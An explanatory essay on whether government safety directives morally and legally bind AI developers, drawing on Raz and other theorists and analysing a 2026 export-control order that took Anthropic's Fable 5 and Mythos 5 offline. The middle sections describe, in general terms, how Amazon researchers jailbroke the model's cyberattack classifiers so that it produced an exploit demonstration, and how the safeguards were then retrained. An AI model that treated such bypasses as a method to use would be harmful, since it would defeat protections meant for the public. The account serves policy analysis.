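# When regulators' safety directives bind AI developers: legitimacy, deference and compliance

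## What it means for a directive to bind

A safety directive is a regulator's instruction to a company to do something, or stop doing it, in order to lower a risk to the public. It can be a general rule for a whole industry or an order to a single firm. Governments have given such directives to airlines and drug makers for decades, and now also give them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and decide when to release them and to whom. An AI safety regulator is a public body that sets rules for those tests and releases, collects incident reports and, where the law allows, orders a firm to hold a model back or repair a safeguard. Whether the firm ought to obey is partly a legal matter, but it also raises an older question in political philosophy about whether anyone can put another under a duty just by telling them what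 to do.

Suppose a developer has finished a model and run its own tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The results fall below the company's limits, and the safety team recommends release on Monday. On Friday the regulator orders the company to wait sixty days while government staff run further tests. The engineers think the order is a mistake because they believe the regulator's concern is based on a test that overstates what the model can do.

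A directive binds a company when the company has a duty to obey it because the regulator issued it. In this case, the company would have a duty to wait even if its engineers were right about the test. That is separate from three other questions the company can ask. The first is whether the order is legally valid, which depends on whether a statute gives the regulator the power to issue it. The second is whether the company will suffer for ignoring the order, which depends on the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it. The third is whether the order is good advice, since sixty more days of testing might find something.

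Whether a directive is legally valid, how it affects a firm in practice, and whether its advice is good are separate questions. A valid order may carry no penalty. A firm may also be ruined by an invalid order before any court hears the case. An outside researcher's blog post may contain better advice than the order without creating any duty to follow it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains why most legal philosophers, following H. L. A. Hart's criticisms, reject the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's view that to have a legal duty is to be subject to a sovereign's command and some risk of harm for disobeying. The highest courts have a duty to apply the law even though nobody will punish them for failing, and sanctions normally reinforce duties that already exist. An English court said in 1984 that the right to disobey the law "is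 not obtainable by the payment of a ...". This matters for a rich company, which might otherwise treat a fine as the price of an early launch.

### Legal power, obedience and moral standing

A body has legal power when the law enables it to issue valid orders. It has de facto authority when people generally obey it and it claims a right to their obedience, whether or not it has that right. It has legitimate authority when it has the moral standing to place others under a duty by telling them what to do. Joseph Raz, an influential modern theorist of authority, uses "authority" on its own to mean legitimate authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) notes that many theorists outside political philosophy, including Max Weber, say a state has legitimate authority if its citizens accept its claim to rule, which philosophers would call de facto authority.

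Legal power, de facto authority and a moral claim to obedience can each exist without the other two. A legislature may create an AI regulator by valid statute but give it no staff who understand the models, and the industry may ignore it. That regulator has legal power but little de facto authority, and it may also have no moral claim to obedience. Developers may have obeyed a ministry's directives for years under a statute that never covered AI. Unless something else gives the ministry moral standing, it has only de facto authority.

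The most disputed case is legitimate authority without legal power or general compliance. Suppose the main developers promise to follow the release decisions of an independent panel that has no legal power, and within a year most of them stop. Anyone who thinks consent can create authority would say the firms still owe the panel obedience. The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma would disagree, because on his analysis in *The Nature of Authority*, a body that cannot get people to act and has no threat behind its instructions lacks practical authority altogether. But Himma separates what authority is from whether it is morally justified, so he and the consent theorist disagree less than it first appears.

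A regulator might have the right to force a company to stop even if the company had no duty to obey. The philosopher David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, uses Raz's example of a householder who has no authority to instruct his neighbours to stop filling his garden with bonfire smoke, but may well have the right to make them stop by lighting bonfires of his own. Similarly, a government might have the right to cut the power to a data centre running a dangerous model, whatever its owner has agreed to. Some philosophers think that states have only this liberty to issue and enforce rules, perhaps with a duty on everyone else not to interfere. A developer that took this view would let inspectors in when they came, but would see nothing wrong in releasing the model before they arrived.

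### Obeying without agreeing

Practical authority is authority over what people do, and epistemic authority is authority over what they believe. A sergeant who tells a soldier to march gives him a reason to march, and an oncologist who tells a patient that she has cancer gives her a reason to believe it. Himma argues that neither kind of authority implies the other. The oncologist remains an expert on cancer no matter how many patients ignore her, and the sergeant doesn't have to know more than the soldier about whether marching is a good idea.

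The distinction is easy to miss because safety regulators usually issue both findings and orders. In the example, the regulator might publish a finding that the model gives real help to an amateur virologist, along with its order to wait. The order concerns only conduct, so the engineers may study the finding, conclude that the evidence is weak and keep that view. The company fully complies by keeping the model on its own servers for sixty days, during which the engineers can write a rebuttal and the lawyers can appeal. Deferring, in this sense, means acting on another's judgement in place of one's own, and it doesn't require a change of mind.

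Heidi Hurd, a legal philosopher, rejects this picture and argues that political authorities are epistemic authorities about duties that people already have. If she is right, the order to wait is evidence that release would be wrong, and better evidence would defeat it. Once the engineers had shown that the test was faulty, they would have no duty to wait. Hurd's view fits an expert agency fairly well. It is harder to apply to a judge who tells a witness to answer a question, because the witness does not seem to be learning about a duty she already had.

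Owens thinks that obedience also shifts responsibility. If an officer validly orders a soldier to confiscate a car, the owner should complain to the officer, even if the confiscation was unwise. If the officer had only asked, the soldier would have to answer for it too. In the example, the regulator must therefore answer for the harm the delay causes, such as harm to hospitals that the model could have helped defend against hackers in those sixty days. Owens adds that a subordinate must still check that the order lies within the superior's remit, and answers for how he carries it out. Responsibility also doesn't pass to a superior who never gave an order, so a developer could not blame the regulator when a model did harm in a way that no directive had addressed. AI raises a further difficulty because the developer often knows things about the model that the regulator does not. It would be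 odd if a company could keep a worrying test result to itself, obey a lax directive and pass on the blame.

### A duty that comes from the source

A reason to do something usually lies in the merits of doing it. Exercise improves one's health but takes up time, and one weighs the two. A parent who answers a child's "why?" with "because I told you to" is giving a different kind of reason, which Adams examines in *In Defense of Content-Independence* by varying the command and who gives it. If a parent tells a child to go to bed, she has a duty to do so, and if the parent tells her to eat her peas instead, she has a duty to do that. She has no such duty if a stranger tells her to go to bed, so the duty depends on the source of the command. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent because changing what the speaker commands changes which act the reason favours, but not whether the reason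 exists or how much it weighs.

If the regulator has authority over the developer, the developer has a duty to comply with a directive because the regulator issued it, not because of its content. If the regulator had ordered the company to report an incident within three days instead of ordering a sixty-day delay, the company would have had a duty to comply with that too. If a rival developer sent an identically worded demand for a sixty-day delay, the company would have no duty to comply. The engineers' complaint about the test concerns the content of the order. It may be an excellent reason to ask the regulator to withdraw the order, but it does not by itself release the company from its duty.

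Critics find it alarming that a directive could bind people regardless of its content. The political theorist George Klosko has argued that such content-independent duties conflict with the idea of limited government, since nobody thinks that a law restoring slavery would bind. Adams agrees about slavery but rejects the conclusion. Adams argues that some mistaken orders have to bind, because otherwise everyone would act on their own view of the merits and the authority could coordinate nothing. But an order to commit an egregious injustice shows that the judgement of the body that gave it is so bad that it has no authority over anyone. On this view, the content of an order matters as evidence about its source. Adams admits that this reply depends on Raz's theory, and leaves those who base authority on democracy or hypothetical consent to find their own.

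The reply is also drastic, since a single monstrous order cancels all the regulator's other orders until the regulator recovers its standing. For a safety regulator, limits of scope seem to deal with many of the same bad orders without cancelling the others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction displaces an employee's thought that some other task would be more efficient, but not the thought that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. (Raz calls a reason that displaces others in this way "pre-emptive".) An AI regulator with a remit to prevent catastrophes might bind a developer on tests and release dates. Its order to stop a model answering questions about a minister's finances would fall outside that remit, and the company could refuse it while continuing to obey the rest.

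Other considerations can also outweigh a binding directive. If the model were the only way to stop an ongoing attack on a hospital network, the company might be right to use it on day thirty, even though it had a real duty to wait.

### Advice, threats, requests and orders

Regulators influence developers in several ways, and only some of them involve orders.

| | Example | What the developer gets |
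|---|---|---|
| Advice | Government testers write that they got past a safeguard in an afternoon, and that the company would be wise to fix it before launch. | A reason as good as the testers' evidence and skill |
| Threat | An official says that if the company releases the model it can forget about government contracts. | A reason as strong as the loss is large and likely |
| Request | The regulator, with no law behind it, asks for two weeks' early access to the next model. | A new reason to share the model, which the company may weigh and decline |
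| Order | The regulator instructs the company not to release the model before 1 March. | A duty to wait, if the regulator has authority, whatever the company thinks of the date |

Threats and orders often come together, but they work differently. Adams compares a robber who threatens to kill with one who threatens a weak poke in the arm. The victim has a very strong reason to hand over his wallet to the first and hardly any to the second. A company that obeys only because of the fine is in the victim's position. If parliament abolished the fine, the company would lose its reason to obey, but any duty to obey would remain.

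Requests are more puzzling. *Giving Practical Reasons*, by the philosopher David Enoch, opens with an author who gives a colleague a new reason to read a mediocre draft by asking them to read it. Building on this, Lewis (2018) argues in *The discretionary normativity of requests* that a command creates an obligation, while a request creates a reason that falls short of one. He uses "demand" for pressing an obligation that already exists. Owens thinks that a request can sometimes oblige, as when a friend asks for help with moving house, but not by declaring an intention to bind, as an order does. The disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem. If a developer has publicly promised government testers early access and the regulator asks for it, both Lewis and Owens would say that the company must agree, mainly because of the promise.

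Telling a request from an order is the bigger practical problem. Lewis describes a bus mechanic who says to her apprentice, "Please would you change the oils". An apprentice who took this as optional would have badly misunderstood her. According to Owens, employers, teachers and hosts use this ambiguity tactically, and if the speaker can also coerce the listener, it may be unclear whether the listener is facing a threat. A developer that receives a "voluntary" letter from a ministry that buys its models and can rewrite its rules must also work out whether it has been given an order, and it is less certain than the apprentice about who is in charge. A company can't obey an order that nobody has given, so a regulator that wants to bind it has to say that it is giving an order. On Owens's account, the regulator takes on responsibility when it does so.

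### A company as the subject of authority

The people in these examples are soldiers, children and apprentices, and most theories of authority are about individuals. A frontier developer is a company, with a safety team that runs evaluations, managers who weigh the results against a launch date, a board, and owners who expect a return. When outsiders say the company judges a model to be safe, they are describing the result of a procedure in which these people take part, often without agreeing. Many of the reasons that should guide that procedure concern people outside the company, including those who will never use the model but could be harmed by someone who does. The company has duties to those people whether or not a regulator exists.

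Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have moral duties of its own. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, argues that a corporation can be a rational, moral agent that exists separately from its members, and that it even has emotions, which sceptics had denied. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, start instead from a corporation's relations with others and require it to be able to recognise its authority relations with them. A developer would presumably meet that requirement if its procedures brought a regulator's order to someone who could stop a launch.

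If firms are moral agents, it seems to follow that they have basic moral rights. Rehg finds this implausible and calls the difficulty the "corporate autonomy problem." It matters here because well-known objections to authority start from such rights. Robert Paul Wolff could not see how an autonomous agent might rightly ignore the character of an act and rely on someone else's fallible will. John Simmons and Leslie Green hold that every person has a right not to have others impose duties on them, and that only consent can waive this right.

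These objections are much weaker when the directive applies to a company. Choosing a religion or a spouse matters partly because the choice is one's own, and a life can go worse if someone else makes it, even if they choose well. Few people's lives, if any, go worse in that way when a regulator sets a release date. People inside the company do have claims of their own, since an engineer may have a serious moral objection to what an order requires of her and the owners have property at stake. But a sixty-day delay seldom troubles anyone's conscience, and the engineer's managers already overrule her on such matters.

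A release decision also affects people outside the firm. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects and options when they cannot do the same in return. He argues that such power needs legitimate procedures and proper authority even when its holder has good aims. Lazar is writing about opaque computer systems and the governments and companies that use them to govern people, but a decision to release a model that could help a stranger build a weapon looks like power in his sense. A developer that insists on its own judgement is then claiming to decide for outsiders, who can ask what gives it the right to do so, just as the developer asks the regulator.

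A company is not under anyone's authority merely because its claim to autonomy is weak. A stranger has no authority to send a child to bed, however little autonomy the child has. A regulator therefore needs a positive ground for its claim to authority. One candidate is Raz's normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority has legitimate power over people when they would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves.

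## What governments told AI developers to do in 2026, and by what legal power

Whether a regulator meets a test like Raz's depends partly on what it orders, the evidence it relies on and the procedure it follows. Governments' instructions to AI developers in 2026 ranged from a letter backed by criminal penalties to an accord with no legal penalty. The letter took two of the world's most capable models offline in under five hours. No court ruled on whether the department that sent it had the power to do so.

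### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one underlying model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past such safeguards.

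Before the release, Anthropic spent weeks testing the safeguards with federal officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing a source close to the company, reports that Anthropic had told the government the planned date several times and that the government had not objected.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that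 an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw it. But a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details of the threat.

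Both accounts agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn before they had issued any legal instrument, and that Anthropic kept it running. They disagree about whether the company knew enough to judge what it was being asked to do. It had some information by that evening, since its own statement that night mentions verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It is also unclear what kind of instruction Anthropic had received. If Sacks is right that the administration asked, the company was free to decline, though a ninety-minute deadline suggests that officials expected it to comply.

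At 5.21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It was plainly an order, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details of the concern.

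The letter's terms left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. The AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models, also lost access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but he does not describe a narrower way the company could have complied that evening.

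Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, said that the company was complying but disagreed with the order. The company thought that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description. Outsiders can't tell whether the company switched the models off because it thought it had a duty to or because of the penalties.

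### What the jailbreak revealed

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. By its account, Amazon's researchers had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic describes as minor and previously known, and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older Opus 4.8 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

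Anthropic also explains why its safeguards should have blocked something so ordinary. It sets the classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin between the requests they allow and the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets only into this margin. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and nobody had found one in Fable 5 despite thousands of hours of attempts before the launch. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer.

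The government took the jailbreak much more seriously. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

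Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, but it doesn't settle officials' concern about the barrier between Fable 5 and the full abilities of Mythos 5. Outside researchers had crossed that barrier within days, so it might have other gaps. Officials told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. If so, the same jailbreak would matter less in GPT-5.5, because that model is less capable. How much one narrow gap raises the chance of a wide one is an empirical question. Anthropic had far more test data on it, but the government may have had intelligence that the company lacked.

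Anthropic had also encouraged officials to think of the model as a weapon. It had held back an earlier version of Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

Many security specialists sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, since the researchers had asked the questions that defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic and could judge only the evidence in it.

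Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done this evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests models (S&P Global, 2026). If CAISI evaluated the jailbreak between Amazon's call and 5.21 p.m. on Friday, it had less than a day to do so.

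### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, lists them. The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, an explanation of why comparable models remained on sale, and the criteria for lifting the restriction. They also asked whether the department had told Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. A developer would need these answers to contest an order or work out how to satisfy it.

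On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not explain this commitment. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, which makes sense if officials were concerned with who the users were.

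The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after the order, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the technique in Amazon's report. By the company's figures, it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

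Each side can find support in this outcome. Anthropic eventually fixed the bypass, which was one of the two things Sacks said the administration had asked for at the start. But if CAISI's testers thought even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why the model had to be offline during the repair. The only source for CAISI's opinion is Anthropic, the company it had just tested, and a very strong safeguard can still have a gap worth closing.

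Anthropic also committed to give government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. No such scale existed on 12 June. If it had, Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's finding a low score for added capability, and officials could have been made to say where they disagreed.

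### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau usually controls an item by putting it on a published list, which applies to every exporter. But it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, informing the company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public comment period. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does.

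Lutnick cited two grounds. One was a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation that allows such a letter where there is an "unacceptable risk" of an item reaching a military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. His order, however, covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. To defend the order, the department would have to argue that a Canadian's access might be diverted to a Russian or Chinese spy agency, and that it had no narrower way to prevent this.

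The department's other legal ground was a section of the 2018 Act that covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the section to require.

Both grounds also require an export, and this is the weakest part of the government's case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, known as a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats it as an export to China.

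The rule fits some of Anthropic's employees fairly well. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein, a law professor, regards weights as the clearest fit for export control, so a foreign engineer who works directly with them may well be receiving controlled technology. But a customer in Toronto who uses the model receives only the text it generates, not the weights.

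For years the bureau's position was that this sort of remote use is not an export. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, which concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. (Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt, so the bill is weaker evidence than the opinions.)

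Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments from the regulations. First, the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Second, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of learning something about a model from its answers probably does not make those answers a controlled release either.

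The government has two replies. The first is that access can transfer a model's abilities through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, so it would be awkward for the company to deny that access can have this effect. Still, distillation takes a great many queries, and the order applied even to someone who asked only one. The second reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would readily cover working exploit code. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models, and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. Cutting off all answers to stop a few dangerous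 ones would also be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay, which discuss the letter's text, are more doubtful. The order looks most defensible as a licence requirement for foreign employees who handle the weights. Its application to everyone else, which forced Anthropic to shut the models down, looks much less defensible.

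On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the government in Washington. It employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada, so the order cut off part of its staff. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside as beyond the government's statutory powers, and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion dropped it once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

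The 2018 Act would also make a later challenge harder, because it exempts export control decisions from the ordinary form of court review for federal agencies. A challenger could mainly argue that the department went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution. The Commerce Department had de facto authority over Anthropic for eighteen days, but whether it had the legal power is still an open question.

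### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to thirty days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners who get it early. An executive order directs federal agencies, and this one does not require developers to hand over anything. The framework's terms are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check what a participating company has agreed to do or what happens if it withdraws.

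Events in June made the framework look less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown says OpenAI limited the release in response to a government request. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

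This request came with a threat. The threat is only as strong as the legal argument about exports, but a company with a launch date may prefer not to test that argument. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Some observers suspected a personal motive because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, though Sacks denied any connection.

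The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), of 29 September, has even less legal basis. It is a set of voluntary commitments between AI companies and the president that are "morally binding" but not legally binding. Whether the accord obliges the companies to follow later instructions depends on what they promised.

In October the administration's AI task force told developers to report safety incidents and remedy them. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that missed one of these deadlines would break its commitment but would not violate a statute.

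### Statutory powers in the European Union, California and New York

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that even if the government was right about the jailbreak, it needed a standard process for checking the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create an agency for this. The European Union already has a roughly similar process in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, the category that includes Claude and GPT, began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

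If Amazon had taken its report to Brussels, the Commission could have required the developer to supply documents and information about the model and its safeguards. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before any of this, it may open a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

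The Act calls many of these steps "requests", but they are orders in the sense used here. A provider that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has begun with the mildest of these powers by sending its first requests for information.

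American states have given themselves narrower powers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

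New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Under these two laws alone, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running in June, though it might have had to report the jailbreak if it was serious enough to count as an incident.

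| Instrument | Issued by | Legal source | Penalty | Way to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 12 June to Anthropic (lifted 30 June) | US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations; disputed for remote use | Criminal and civil penalties | Appeal within the department; narrow grounds in court |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | US president, through federal agencies | Executive order; participation is voluntary | None in the order, but officials point to export controls | None; a developer can decline to take part |
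| White House Accord, with the December deadlines | White House and the companies | The companies' own commitments | None in law | None |
| October message on incidents | White House AI task force | No statutory duty on developers | None in law | None |
| Requests, evaluations, restrictions and recalls | European Commission | EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Hearing before a fine; EU courts |
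| SB 53 | California legislature | State statute, in force | Up to $1 million per violation | Defence in court against the attorney general's suit |
| RAISE Act | New York legislature | State statute, effective 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Defence in court against the attorney general's suit |

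## The service view: authority that helps the developer do what it already should

Even if a court had found the letter of 12 June lawful, Anthropic could still have asked why it should follow an order it thought was a mistake. Raz's answer is that an authority must help the people it directs act on the reasons they already have. He called this the service conception of authority, and Himma describes it as the most influential theory of practical authority. Raz developed it in "Authority and Justification" (1985) and *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

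Raz starts with an arbitrator. Two people can't settle a dispute, perhaps over who should pay for a repair, so they agree to let a third person decide. The arbitrator should consider everything relevant, such as who caused the damage and what the two had promised each other. Once he has decided, each of them ought to do as he says because he says so. They shouldn't weigh his decision alongside the question of who caused the damage, because he has already taken that question into account. Raz wrote that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". If the loser could reopen the argument whenever he disliked the result, there would be no point in going to arbitration.

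Raz's conditions for having authority over someone do not include consent, so the Commerce Department could meet them even though no AI developer chose it. The two people in the example did choose their arbitrator, but Raz sets out those conditions separately and uses the example only to show how an authority's decision is connected to the reasons behind it.

### What a regulator has to show

Raz's dependence thesis holds that a regulator should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. A directive to test a model for help with biological weapons meets this standard because the developer already has a duty not to put strangers in serious danger. A directive to delay the model so that a company the government favours can catch up does not, because the developer had no reason to help its rival. The thesis concerns how regulators should decide, and Raz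 doesn't think a directive loses its force whenever the regulator gets the balance of reasons somewhat wrong.

A developer could accept the regulator's directives as binding and try to follow them, or it could work out for itself what it ought to do and try to do that. Under the normal justification thesis, the regulator has authority if the developer would probably come closer to doing what it ought to do under the first policy. The comparison covers a range of decisions, so a single good or bad order doesn't settle it. The second policy is judged by what the company would actually do under pressure from launch schedules and investors, not by what its best engineer would recommend.

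Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, slightly corrects Raz's wording. Raz wrote of "complying" with reasons, which in his vocabulary means acting for those reasons. But someone who follows an order acts on the order, so Hershovitz says that the subject must "conform" better, meaning that she does what the reasons require, whatever her motive. A developer that keeps a dangerous model offline only because the regulator told it to has conformed to its duty to the public, and the public is as safe as if the developer had acted out of duty.

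The result of the comparison depends heavily on which reasons it includes. Raz counts all the reasons that apply to the subject, including moral duties. If only the company's interests counted, a regulator would have authority only where obedience was profitable, and a developer that stood to gain from a reckless launch would not be bound by a directive against it. Raz points out that a military commander should put the defence of the country above the interests of his soldiers. His orders can still serve reasons the soldiers have, if they too ought to defend the country. Likewise, a safety directive may cost a developer a lot of money and still help it do what it should, because the developer has duties to the people its model might harm. The benefits users would lose from a delay also count, as does the owners' money, though no amount of money would justify helping someone start an epidemic.

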